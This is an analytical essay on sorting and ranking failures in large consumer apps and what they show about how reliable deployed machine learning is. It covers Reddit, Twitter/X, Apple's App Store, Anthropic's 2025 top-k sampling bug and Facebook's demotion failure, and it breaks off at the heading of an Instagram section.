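# Sorting and ranking failures in large consumer apps, and what they show about the reliability of deployed machine learning

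## How consumer apps put items in order, and what counts as a sorting failure

In consumer software, ranking means ordering the items on a screen, such as posts in a social feed, results on a search page, products in a shop, or comments under a video. A small site can list its items by date or name, but that is rarely enough for a large one. In a 2023 account of its For You timeline, Twitter described selecting a handful of posts to show each person from roughly 500 million posted a day. Its software did this about 5 billion times a day. At that scale, users are very unlikely to see an item far down the order.

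Programmers have two ways of putting items in order. In a hand-written sort, someone writes a formula, such as votes divided by age, and the software applies it to every item. In a learned ranking, a statistical model fitted to records of past user behaviour, called a ranking model or ranker, gives each item a score, and the software sorts by that score. Large apps combine the two by using learned predictions in a hand-written formula and applying other hand-written rules before and after it.

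A sorting failure, in the broadest sense, is an order that departs from its specification, meaning whatever the company has told users the order is for, in a public statement or in the label on a control. Companies seldom write the specification precisely enough to settle an argument, and much of the literature on ranking failures is disagreement about what the order was supposed to be.

### From a request to a screen

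The companies keep most details of their systems private, but the outline is known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray reconstructed it in *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They found much the same sequence of stages wherever enough material was public.

Before someone opens a feed, automated moderation filters have already removed some items and flagged others for later treatment. Candidate retrieval then picks the few hundred or thousand items that the system will score. Thorburn and colleagues give 500 as a typical number; Twitter picked 1,500 out of hundreds of millions. Where people follow accounts, the candidates are mostly recent posts from those accounts. Elsewhere, a smaller model that needs less computing power than the full ranker often makes a rough first selection. An item that retrieval misses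 never gets a score, however well the ranker would have rated it. Twitter reported that its model for selecting posts from followed accounts had last been updated "several years ago", while the ranker trained continuously.

The ranker then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this particular user will take each of several actions on it. The general word for such recorded actions (clicks, likes, replies, time spent watching) is engagement. Twitter's ranker, a neural network with about 48 million parameters, took in thousands of facts about the user and the post and put out ten probabilities. A formula combines them into one number:

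score = Σ w · P(action)

that is, the probability of each action times a weight for that action, added up. The probabilities come from a model that engineers train for accuracy. The weights are a different sort of thing, since they express a view about how much a reply is worth next to a like. Some companies set them by judgement, and some let software tune them towards a single overriding measure such as retention (whether users come back). Thorburn and colleagues add that the weights need regular attention, because a change in the app can change what an action means. If designers make the like button bigger, more people press it and each like carries less information. The formula has outlived several redesigns of the systems around it: xAI's *x algorithm*, the 2026 code release for the same app under its newer name X, still computes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted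 engagements.

No real platform ranks by engagement alone. Most also use demotions, rules that lower an item's score or position without removing it, often based on flags from the moderation stage. After scoring, further rules adjust the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalises successive posts from the same author. According to NBC New York's summary, Twitter's feed dropped posts from accounts the user had blocked. Last, the software mixes in advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow. On Twitter, all of this took under a second and a half.

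A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. All the numbers in it are invented. Let a like have weight 1, a reply 20, and a report to the moderators −300. (A large negative weight is realistic: Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter's 2023 formula put a high weight on predicted negative feedback.)

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score |
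|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.17 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.02 + 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.27 |

Post B gets fewer likes, more replies and more reports, as a quarrelsome post might. If a moderation filter flags B and the company has a rule that halves the score of flagged posts, B drops to 0.135 and A comes first, as the company intended.

If the rule fails to halve B's score, perhaps because the flag arrives too late or another team has renamed the field the rule reads, B keeps its 0.27 and appears first in the feed. No program crashes, because 0.27 is as valid a number as 0.135 and the software can sort either. This is a silent failure, in which the output changes without triggering an alarm. The user sees a normal-looking feed with a somewhat worse post on top, and the engineer sees a system that is running and answering requests on time.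 Facebook acknowledged a fault in its own demotions in 2022.

### When a person writes the whole sort

Hand-written sorts go wrong too, but there the error has an address. Anyone with the code can put a finger on the line.

*How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) criticizes two common methods for the most familiar case, a list meant to show the highest-rated items first. The first method, which Miller attributed to Urban Dictionary, subtracts negative ratings from positive ones. An item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings scores 1,000 and ranks above an item with 600 positive and 400 negative, which scores 200, although a larger share of the second item's ratings are positive (60% against 55%). The second method, which he attributed to Amazon, divides positive ratings by all ratings. It ranks an item with 2 positive ratings out of 2 above an item with 95 out of 100,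 even though two ratings are almost no evidence.

His remedy was to sort by a cautious estimate. Treat an item's ratings as a sample, ask what share of all possible raters would be positive, and take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that share. Edwin B. Wilson had published the necessary formula in 1927:

lower bound = [ p + z²/2n − z · √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed share of positive ratings, n is the total number of ratings, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The bound is about 0.34 for 2 out of 2 and about 0.89 for 95 out of 100, so the item with more ratings ranks higher. When every rating is positive, the bound simplifies to n/(n + 3.84), so a new item would need 31 straight positive ratings to overtake the one with 95 out of 100. *Bayesian Average Ratings* (Miller, 2012) later proposed a more flexible method. In its simplest form, it adds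 one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative rating to every item before averaging, which gives the two items scores of 0.75 and 0.94.

By Miller's description, Amazon's software calculated the averages correctly, so it would be odd to call the method's failure a bug. The mistake is that the average does not match what shoppers take a list of top-rated products to mean, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal it. Miller also recognized that his own fix, a confidence interval, accounts for small samples but not for people who do not leave ratings. People who find a product mediocre often do not bother to rate it, so he suggested that positive ratings per view or per purchase might sometimes work better than positive ratings per rating.

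A dispute over Reddit turned on something smaller, the position of one sign. Reddit is a forum site where users vote posts up and down, and its "hot" order balances votes against freshness. Let s be a post's upvotes minus its downvotes, and let t be the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed moment on 8 December 2005. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the hot score is

log₁₀(s) + t/45,000

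Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the net votes to draw level with one submitted 12.5 hours later. Nobody objected to that part. For posts below zero, though, the code had a peculiarity, visible in alfg's *Reddit ranking algorithm* (2012), a rewritten copy of the function on the code-sharing site GitHub. The full expression was

log₁₀|s| + sign(s) · t/45,000

with sign(s) equal to 1, 0 or −1. The sign multiplies the time instead of the votes. Once downvotes outnumber upvotes, a post's freshness counts against it, and a score of −10 even ranks above a score of −2.

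In December 2013, eight years after the starting date, t/45,000 was about 5,610. A new post with two net upvotes scored roughly 5,610.5. A new post with two net downvotes scored roughly −5,609.9, far below a year-old post with two net upvotes, which scored about 4,909.7. The corrected version in Rochkind's *reddit 'hot' algorithm, in ruby, with typo fixed* (2012) applies the sign to the votes instead. The downvoted new post then scores about 5,609.9, slightly below the upvoted new post and well above the year-old one.

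Jonathan Rochkind, a systems librarian, raised the issue with Reddit in May 2012, and Ian Greenleaf Young, a San Diego programmer, did the same the following year. A Reddit developer called Rochkind "just incorrect", according to International Business Times' *Reddit bug affects ranking algorithm*, and Young was told "it's that way by design". The fullest defence came from a commenter who was apparently a Reddit administrator, according to Business Insider's *Two Programmers Claim Reddit's Voting Algorithm Is Flawed*. The commenter argued that a post with a negative score would not reach the front page or a community's hot page anyway, that the "new" page sorts by date alone, and that the other routes to popularity hardly use the hot score, so what the formula did below zero was "pretty moot". Some users defended the behaviour itself. One asked, in Alfonso's *Is this voting quirk Reddit's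 worst flaw or its greatest strength?*, why everyone should have to look at a post that cannot get an upvote among its first votes when so much rubbish is coming in.

That defence is strong for busy communities but weaker for quiet ones, where posts with few votes can still appear on the hot page. Young tested quiet communities and found that an early downvote removed a new post from the community's front page, while month-old submissions stayed visible. A single hostile user could therefore hide a new post, and Alfonso reported an allegation that a founder of the meme site Quickmeme had used automated voting accounts to do this to competitors for months. Young also found that a post did not return after he withdrew his downvote. The formula alone does not obviously explain this, because a post should regain its place once its net score rises above zero and the software recalculates. Some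 other part of the system may have been involved.

The developers of Lemmy, an open-source forum program, repaired a ranking fault in October 2023. According to a short comment in the code for the repair, a wrong constant gave heavily downvoted posts a hot rank of exactly 0, and the scheduled job for updating ranks ignored everything with a rank of 0. As a result, those posts sank in the rankings and stayed there.

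Reddit did eventually change its formula. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, printed it "modified to reflect a recent change", with the sign on the vote term, where the critics had wanted it. The same essay raises a different objection. Miller assumed that a new post is worth +1 to a reader who likes it and −1 to one who does not, that a post already seen is worth nothing, and that readers reload the page at random intervals. He then worked out the expected value of showing a post with U upvotes and D downvotes:

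(U − D) / (U + D + 2) · e^(−λt)

where t is now the post's age and λ the rate of reloading. Taking logarithms, which leaves the order unchanged, turns this into Reddit's formula for well-liked posts with one extra term, −ln(U + D + 2). Reddit's version lacks the division by total votes. Take two posts of the same age, one with 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes and the other with 150 upvotes and none. Reddit's formula puts the contested post first, with a net 200 against 150. Miller's puts the unanimous one first, at about 0.99 against 0.20. He did not call this a bug, and he conceded that his own model would sweep away exceptionally good posts too quickly. Whether Reddit's formula is wrong here depends on whether a front page ought to show what most people like or what most people vote on.

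A public ranking formula is not always enough to explain a failure. In October 2015, a post about a mass shooting in Oregon took, by some accounts, more than 12 hours to reach Reddit's front page, and hundreds of users complained that the page had gone stale. Motherboard asked in *Reddit admits its front page is broken* whether someone had changed the algorithm or whether it was failing as the number of users grew, which could not be determined from the formula alone.

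### Five kinds of failure

Complaints about ranking cover five different things, and they call for different evidence.

A wrong formula is a calculation written by a person that does not meet its specification. Sorting by raw average is one example. Reddit's misplaced sign is another, if the critics are right about what the hot page was for.

In some failures, such as the skipped halving, the design is sound but a component does not run as designed. Boykis (2022), in *What we talk about when we talk about The Algo*, gives a hypothetical example from her experience as a machine-learning engineer: the team that logs user data accidentally stops logging location, and "Now your model is inaccurate, but you don't know about it yet." The resulting mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in live use is called training-serving skew.

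A learned score can depart from what its designers intended even when every component runs as designed. The ranker may have learned an unwanted pattern from its training data, or it may predict poorly for certain items or users. The error is spread across millions of fitted numbers, so no line of code contains it.

A ranker with the wrong objective puts items in a bad order even when its predictions are accurate. For example, it may accurately estimate the chance of a reply and use the weights the company set, but replies are a poor measure of what the company wanted, perhaps friendly conversation. A measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people want is called a proxy objective.

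Finally, there is the deliberate choice that users take for a fault. Hacker News, a news forum for programmers, sorts stories by a short formula of votes and age, and one might expect to be able to check the front page with a calculator. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) found that the formula also contained a penalty factor. Stories with "NSA" in the title dropped off quickly, and stories the system classed as controversial took a severe penalty after 40 comments. A reader who saw a popular story sink below weaker ones was looking at a policy. (The site later ended the NSA penalty.)

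Posts A and B can illustrate all five. In every row below except the top one, flagged post B ends up above post A.

| What happened | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| System works as intended | 0.17 | 0.135 |
| Wrong formula: a programmer enters the report weight as +300 | 0.23 | 0.285 |
| Component does not run: the halving is skipped | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Learned score departs from intent: the ranker puts B's chance of a report at 0.0001, when it is really 0.0005 | 0.17 | 0.195 |
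| Wrong objective: hoping for more conversation, the company raises the reply weight to 30, and the extra replies are quarrels | 0.22 | 0.235 |
| Deliberate choice: the company exempts B's author from demotion | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The user sees only that B is on top. Inside the company, a wrong formula or an idle component can be traced to a line of code that does not match the design, or to a date on which the demotions stopped. Learned departures, wrong objectives and deliberate choices leave no such trace, because the software is doing what its current code and settings specify. Telling them apart requires knowing what the ranker predicted, how often people took the action, and what the company was trying to achieve. Outsiders usually have none of this information, and published code supplies only part of it. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for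 Social Media and Politics, described a portion of the ranking code that Twitter released as incomplete without the models, data and parameters. Platforms also change the weights often.

Intent is the hardest of these to establish, partly because the evidence comes mainly from the company. Reddit replied that an apparent typing error in its sorting was "by design", but only the company's word supported that claim, and the later change to the formula weakens it. Hacker News is the opposite case. An outside analysis in 2014 concluded that the site's ranking tended to penalise stories about social issues. In the discussion thread that edwintorok (2014) opened as *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)*, someone writing as one of the site's operators denied any such penalty and attributed the pattern mostly to users flagging the stories and to software that detects rings of colluding voters.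 If that is right, readers had mistaken the combined effect of user flags and an automated detector for an editorial policy. Outsiders could not have told the difference from the front page, and they had no way to check the operator's explanation.

The same uncertainty contributes to political suspicion. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media-research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that many conservatives believed the platform was restricting their reach under its earlier management, while under Elon Musk critics have said the same about accounts opposed to his views. Company staff may not be able to settle such a complaint quickly. Boykis describes a feed as a mix of learned models, fixed rules and the outcomes of meetings, and writes that many people in a company, sometimes including the engineers who build the system, do not know why it showed a user a particular post.

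## Incidents whose cause was made public

Companies occasionally find out why a ranking went wrong and publish the reason. Twitter, Apple, Anthropic and X (Twitter's later name) have each given a public account of a disputed ranking. The accounts differ considerably in how much outsiders can check.

### Twitter's block counts, February 2023

Twitter's users can block accounts they want nothing to do with, and the recommendation algorithm counted those blocks against the blocked account. Elon Musk, who had bought the company in 2022, held that the algorithm ought to judge the number of blocks against the number of followers. (He called this a "percentile block count", but his example, blocks equal to 0.1% of followers, suggests an ordinary percentage.)

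The problem first appeared in Musk's own view counts. Platformer's *Elon Musk fires a top Twitter engineer over his declining view count* described a meeting in early February 2023 at which he complained that his account, with more than 100 million followers, was getting only tens of thousands of impressions (displays of a post on someone's screen). Engineers had already looked for an artificial limit on his reach and found no evidence of one. When a senior engineer suggested that the public was losing interest in him, Musk fired the engineer. Musk had also run his own test, making his account private for a day. He wrote in a post on 2 February, reproduced by Entrepreneur (2023), that the test had "helped identify some issues with the system".

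On 12 February Musk announced two faults at Twitter and said engineers had fixed both. He said the recommendation algorithm had been using the absolute number of blocks, "causing accounts with many followers to be dumped". He also said the service that delivered new posts to the Following feed had been overloading whenever he posted, so up to 95% of his posts were never delivered. Zee News' *Elon Musk Spends Long Day at Twitter HQ* and Lokmat Times (2023) carried the same agency report, so both rely on a single statement by Musk.

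Two invented accounts show how much the choice of count matters. The cut-offs are invented too.

| | Large account | Small account |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Blocks | 100,000 | 500 |
| Blocks as a share of followers | 0.1% | 5% |
| Demoted if the limit is 1,000 blocks? | Yes | No |
| Demoted if the limit is 1% of followers? | No | Yes |

Each rule demotes the account that the other does not. Musk added that it was trivial to have automated accounts block somebody in bulk, but his remedy protects only large accounts against this. The large account would need another 900,000 blocks to pass 1%. For an account with 10,000 followers and no blocks, his remedy reduces the number of bots an enemy needs from about 1,000 to about 100.

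It is therefore less obvious that using the absolute count was an error. An account blocked by 100,000 people has annoyed many users, and an earlier team might have wanted the ranking to reflect that. The formula was wrong if Musk was right about its purpose; otherwise, he replaced one policy with another. He did not say when the fault began or how many accounts it affected. Nor can anyone say how much the block rule lowered his own figures, because failed deliveries, waning interest, and the many users who had blocked or muted him, and would not see his posts under any ranking, could also have lowered them.

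The repair was separate from a change reportedly made within a day of it. That same Sunday, a post by Musk about the Super Bowl drew about 9.1 million impressions, against nearly 29 million for one by President Biden. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which relied on interviews and internal documents, roughly 80 people then worked on Musk's reach under threat of dismissal. By Monday afternoon they had deployed code that boosted his posts by a factor of 1,000 and exempted them from the rules that stop one account from flooding a feed. The code was known internally as the "power user multiplier" and applied only to Musk. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’*, reported that Musk called the article "bogus", and Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* (2023) quoted a post in which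 he said that six months of his own figures disproved it and admitted only to a brief bug.

Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024) provide independent data in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*. They collected everything Musk and Biden posted from 1 to 21 February and compared impressions with those of the first week. Between 13 and 16 February, Musk's running average rose to about four standard deviations above its earlier level, while Biden's showed no similar rise. The share of viewers who liked a Musk post did not change, so Gravino and colleagues ruled out the explanation that his posts had spread because they were unusually engaging.

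A corrected block count would be a poor explanation for this pattern, because it should have helped other large accounts too, and the effect should not have ended after four days. A boost for one account fits better, but so does a short-lived bug that happened to favour Musk's posts. With only one comparison account, the data are not enough to choose between Platformer's explanation and Musk's.

### Apple's own apps in App Store search

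Someone who searches Apple's App Store for "podcast" presumably expects podcast apps, with the most relevant and popular ones near the top. The order matters commercially. Apple said that about two-thirds of app downloads began with a search, according to a September 2019 New York Times report excerpted in cur.at's *How Apple’s Apps Topped Rivals in the App Store It Controls*.

In May 2018 that search returned Apple's own podcast app first. *How Apple stacked the App Store with its own products* (The Loop, 2019), citing the Times, reported that on some days a user had to scroll past as many as 14 Apple apps to reach one from another publisher. Business Insider noted that Apple's apps also pushed Spotify and Netflix down the results for terms such as "music" and "TV".

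Two newspapers found this from outside Apple, using different methods. The Times used six years of search results recorded by Sensor Tower, an analytics firm. AppleInsider's *Prominent Apple apps in App Store search results face more criticism* described the data as rankings of more than 1,800 apps across 13 keywords since 2013. The Wall Street Journal had run more than 600 searches of its own on six iPhones in June 2019. For each Apple app, it tried three popular keywords from the app's category and noted whether the app came first. According to figures quoted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), 11 Apple apps came first in all three searches, 16 in two, 8 in one and 4 in none.

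The Journal also reported that Audiobooks.com had largely held first place for "audiobooks" for nearly two years before Apple Books overtook it in September 2018, soon after Apple began marketing audiobooks directly.

In July 2019, after the Journal's article, Apple denied favouring its own apps, as The Next Web reported in *Apple denies favoring its own apps in App Store search results* (2019). In September, two senior executives, Phil Schiller and Eddy Cue, told the Times that Apple had since adjusted the algorithm so that fewer of its own apps appeared at the top. They maintained that the algorithm had been working properly all along and that Apple had chosen to handicap itself to help other developers. *Apple Apps in App Store Search Results* (2019), which extracts the passage from the article by Jack Nicas and Keith Collins, quotes Schiller as saying, "This wasn't a mistake".

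That is hard to reconcile with the list of 14. Popularity and a good name could explain why Apple's podcast app came first, but they do not readily explain why a dozen other Apple products came before every rival podcast app. If the algorithm was working properly, either its specification allowed this or "properly" meant only that the software ran without error. After the adjustment, Sensor Tower still found Apple apps in first place for more than 700 search terms, including some for which competitors' apps were more relevant and more popular.

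The Journal's counts are evidence against a rule that always put Apple's apps first. Under such a rule, all 39 apps would have ranked first in all three searches, and the Journal found that 11 did. That result could come from a moderate bonus for Apple's apps or from an even-handed algorithm applied to popular apps with plain names. An industry analyst's article, Stratechery's *App Stores*, says in its summary that Apple was "likely being honest" about search. However, Apple's executives were speaking while the company faced antitrust complaints in the United States, Europe and Russia, where admitting deliberate favouritism could have been expensive.

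Whatever the reason, Apple's apps crowded the top of some searches for at least a year. The Times example dates from May 2018 and the Journal's searches from June 2019.

### Claude's missing token, August and September 2025

A chat assistant sorts candidates every time it adds a word, though it doesn't display them as a list. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software discards the many improbable tokens, because occasionally drawing one would produce nonsense, and then draws one of the rest at random, weighted by probability.

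Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the two operations involved. Top-k selection returns the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling goes down the list from the most probable token and stops when the probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Both require the most probable tokens to be ranked correctly. Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more, so the software has to rank the tokens using numbers computed on different chips.

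An exact top-k always finds the true k highest values. An approximate top-k is faster and tolerates small errors. One common method divides the list into groups, keeps the best value in each group and sorts only the winners. Take eight tokens in four groups, with invented probabilities (0.50, 0.03), (0.20, 0.01), (0.12, 0.10) and (0.03, 0.01), and let k be 4:

| Method | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Exact top-4 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.12, 0.10 |
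| Approximate top-4, working as designed | 0.50, 0.20, 0.12, 0.03 |
| Approximate top-4 with a serious fault | 0.20, 0.12, 0.03, 0.01 |

The approximation drops the 0.10 token because it shares a group with a more probable one, but it always keeps the 0.50 token, which is the most probable in any group. Anthropic accepted the approximation because it expected any errors to affect the least probable tokens, where they should not matter. During the incident, the software sometimes dropped the most probable token instead.

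A workaround for one fault had been hiding another. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, the software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how randomly the software chooses tokens, and at zero it should always choose the most probable one. The engineers added a workaround.

The cause of that fault was a mismatch in numerical precision. The models computed probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. The chip's vector processor natively uses a 32-bit format, fp32, which keeps about seven. To save time, the compiler (the program that turns Anthropic's code into chip instructions) could convert some operations to fp32 and leave others in bf16. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.4009 and 0.4000,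 they differ in fp32, but both round to about 0.4004 in bf16. If one step finds the highest value in fp32, 0.4009, and the next keeps only tokens whose bf16 value is at least that high, the most probable token is dropped. The real code was more involved, but the result was similar. Different steps ranked different tokens highest, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped.

In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August), Anthropic deployed a rewrite that dealt with the precision problem. The engineers also removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. This exposed a second, older bug that the workaround had masked for months. The compiled approximate top-k operation returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

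Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change on that model on 4 September, after about ten days. User complaints about Opus 3 seemed consistent with the same bug, so the company rolled back the change there on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, as a precaution. It then replaced the approximate top-k operation with an exact one. The company had used the approximation because exact top-k was prohibitively slow, but its engineers found during the investigation that this was no longer true.

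Anthropic's testing missed a fault at the core of text generation, even though the company ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and released changes to small groups of users first. By its account, the evaluations were too noisy and did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that picks an odd word in the middle of a calculation may still reach the right answer, and a benchmark that checks only the answer would count that as a success. The bug was also inconsistent. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were on.

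User reports had a different weakness because they covered three problems at once. Complaints began in early August, before the top-k bug was live, because a routing error was sending some requests to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August made the routing error much worse, so complaints jumped a few days after the top-k release for an unrelated reason. Meanwhile a third bug was occasionally putting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Still, *Model output quality* (2025), the log Anthropic kept during the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

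InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests". A unit test automatically runs one small piece of code on an input with a known answer whenever the code changes. Hearn objected that Anthropic's remedy relied on still more evaluations of the whole model. He has a point, since top-k is one of the few parts of a language model for which a programmer can write down the correct answer. Anthropic's engineers did eventually write a short program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU. A routine test would have caught the bug earlier only if it happened to use one of the batch sizes that triggered it.

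### The missing mutuals at X, July 2026

On X, a mutual is an account that you follow and that follows you back, roughly the platform's equivalent of a friend. The older timeline often showed posts that friends had liked, even when few other people had. According to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026), this made the site feel like a smaller community.

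By early 2026 users were seeing much less of the people they followed. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026) collects some informal counts. Twitter had claimed in 2023 that about half of the For You feed came from followed accounts. In February 2026 the researcher Jonathan Stray used an AI tool to check his own feed and got 16%, and two people he persuaded to try it got 5% and 11%. In April, another count found 27% for a user who followed fewer than 300 accounts. Four feeds are not a representative sample, but all four figures are well below half.

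On 13 July Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced a "small tweak" to make people's posts more visible to their mutuals. "We noticed this data was missing from the algo", he wrote in a post embedded in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). He said that, as a result, friends had appeared less in users' replies and the reply section had come to feel like a battleground full of strangers.

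Suppose a user replies to 10% of posts by friends and 1% of posts by strangers, and one candidate post in ten is by a friend. If the field that identifies friends is missing, and the ranker has no other way to tell them from strangers, the best it can do is predict the average rate for every post, which is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%. That is about a fifth of the true rate for friends' posts and nearly double the rate for strangers'. A real ranker has other data, such as whom the user has replied to before, so the distortion would be smaller, but the failure would still raise no error.

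Bier did not say how the data had gone missing, as a writer for The Verge pointed out in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they’re fixing it)*. Someone may have dropped the field by accident during a rebuild, or the new ranker may never have had it. X had claimed to have removed hand-made features from its ranking model, which would be an obvious way to lose such a field. Bier also did not say when the omission began, so nobody outside X can say how long it lasted.

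The company ran a live test before releasing the change to everyone. Protos' *Crypto Twitter is back* gives Bier's figures: replies rose by 3.15%, original posts by 1.8%, and the reach of small accounts by 1.19%. The test began on a Friday and the change shipped late on the following Monday, so the test covered little more than a weekend, when people may well use the app differently. Bier also told a user that people were now "sending double our average of original posts & replies". That doubling and the 3% rise in the test cannot both be the ordinary effect of the change. Bier gave the larger figure to an enthusiastic user while many people were celebrating the change and posting about it. However, a test of this sort may understate the benefit, because if X gave the new ranking to only one of two friends, the other would still have been seeing posts from strangers.

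In the feed where followed accounts had made up 27% of items in April, they made up 37% of the first 300 items after the change, though X had altered other things in the intervening months. Many users were delighted, but some soon complained of the opposite problem. One, quoted in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, liked their mutuals but did not want to see only posts from them. Another found that every post in the feed now came from a mutual and wondered what was happening on the rest of the site. Bier's announcement did not separate the repair, which was restoring a missing input, from the choice of how much weight to give it. X has published no target for how many posts from friends a feed should contain, so the complaints cannot be measured against one.

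### Why the published causes are simple ones

A public explanation of an incident can establish that a certain kind of fault occurs in a large commercial system, and how it came about. Anthropic's is the most useful of the four because it names the operation, the compiler setting and the sequence of changes, so other engineers who use the same compiler could look for the same problem. Musk's and Bier's explanations are each only a sentence or two, and outsiders have to take them on trust.

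In all three incidents, the published cause was a specific fault: a count that should have been a proportion, a faulty operation in compiled code, or a missing field. None of the published causes was a pattern that a model had learned from its data. This does not show that the learned parts of these systems are sound and that failures come from the ordinary software around them.

The published record cannot support that conclusion, because an incident enters it only if someone notices the fault and isolates it, and the company is willing to talk. Discrete faults are more likely to meet each of these conditions. An engineer can switch one off and watch the symptoms disappear, and the press office can briefly explain the fault and say it is fixed. A learned error is harder to trace, and the next round of training may remove it before anyone has understood it. Suppose a hundred incidents divide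 evenly between the two kinds, and companies trace and publish one in five of the discrete faults but one in fifty of the learned errors. The public would then hear of ten discrete faults and one learned error.

Publicity also depends on who complains. Twitter's block-count fault came to light because the company's owner was unhappy with his own engagement numbers. A bookseller or local newspaper with the same problem would probably not have had so many engineers investigating it. Apple commented after two national newspapers confronted it with data.

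Companies also tend to explain themselves in response to accusations, and this affects which facts they give. Anthropic's users suspected that it was quietly serving them a worse model to save capacity, and the company denied this near the top of its postmortem, before describing any of the bugs. It added that it does not usually share this much technical detail but did so because of the scope and complexity of the problems, which suggests that its smaller incidents presumably go unreported.

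## Incidents that companies admitted but did not explain

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has confirmed at least three ranking failures since 2022 while saying almost nothing about why they happened. The first is the best documented, but only because someone leaked an internal report on it.

### Facebook's demotions, 2019 to 2022

Facebook's main feed, the News Feed, depends heavily on demotions. Mark Zuckerberg gave the reason in 2018, writing that wherever the company draws the line on what it allows, people engage more with a post as it gets closer to that line, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. A ranker that predicts engagement will therefore tend to score such posts highly, and demotions have to lower those scores.

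In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022), which was based on a leaked report, the feed was distributing posts it should have suppressed, from accounts that Facebook had classed as repeat offenders after reviews by outside fact-checkers. Views of these posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

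The internal investigation found that Facebook had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media during this period. The report called the episode a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that it had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks", the company's term for harmful content.

The range of posts suggests that the fault was probably in a component the demotions share, such as the step that applies them to the score. A fact-checker's verdict, a nudity detector and a list of state broadcasters are quite different sources of flags, so demotions based on all of them would be unlikely to fail for separate reasons. Meta has not confirmed this explanation.

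According to the internal documents, the bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. That delay made it hard to find, because engineers faced with a sudden surge usually look first at whatever changed just before it. Something else presumably triggered the bug, perhaps a change in another part of the system, but Meta has not said what.

The surges kept stopping by themselves. Engineers cannot observe the fault between surges or tell whether a repair has worked, and any change they make in the week a surge subsides will look like a fix. Misinformation also rises and falls with the news, so at first engineers could mistake a surge for real demand.

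The fault may also have been partial. Suppose, for illustration, that a working demotion halves an account's views. Views would have doubled if every demotion had failed, but risen by 30% if only three in ten had. In the second case, an engineer who checked a single post would probably have found its demotion working.

Meta described the effect as much milder than the leaked report did. Spokesperson Joe Osborne told The Verge that the company had found inconsistencies in demotion on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". He said engineers had traced the cause to a software bug, which had no meaningful long-term effect on the company's metrics and did not affect posts that qualified for deletion. *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) reports that Osborne also argued on Twitter that the effect was slight because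 only a "very small" number of posts were eligible for demotion, but gave no data.

The two descriptions are compatible. If posts due for demotion normally account for 1% of views (an invented figure), a 30% rise takes them to 1.3%, or three extra views in every thousand. That is a small increase averaged over the whole feed, but it could still be a great many views of misinformation, concentrated among the people most likely to be shown it. The "half of all News Feed views" may only mean that half of all views passed through the faulty component, not that half were views of harmful posts. Carpenter asked how many additional views the posts had received and which kinds had benefited most. Meta has not published an answer to either question.

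The phrase "a software bug" also left unclear what kind of failure this was. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry titled *Facebook Internally Reported Failure of Ranking Algorithm, Exposing Harmful Content to Viewers*, with an automatically generated classification that lists AI as the main cause. Osborne's wording, however, suggests an ordinary programming error in the rules around the ranker. If so, the ranker may have worked correctly throughout, and the case is evidence about the reliability of the software surrounding a learned model. The four news reports in the entry all date from 2022, and Meta does not appear to have explained the bug since.

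### Violent videos on Instagram Reels, February 2025

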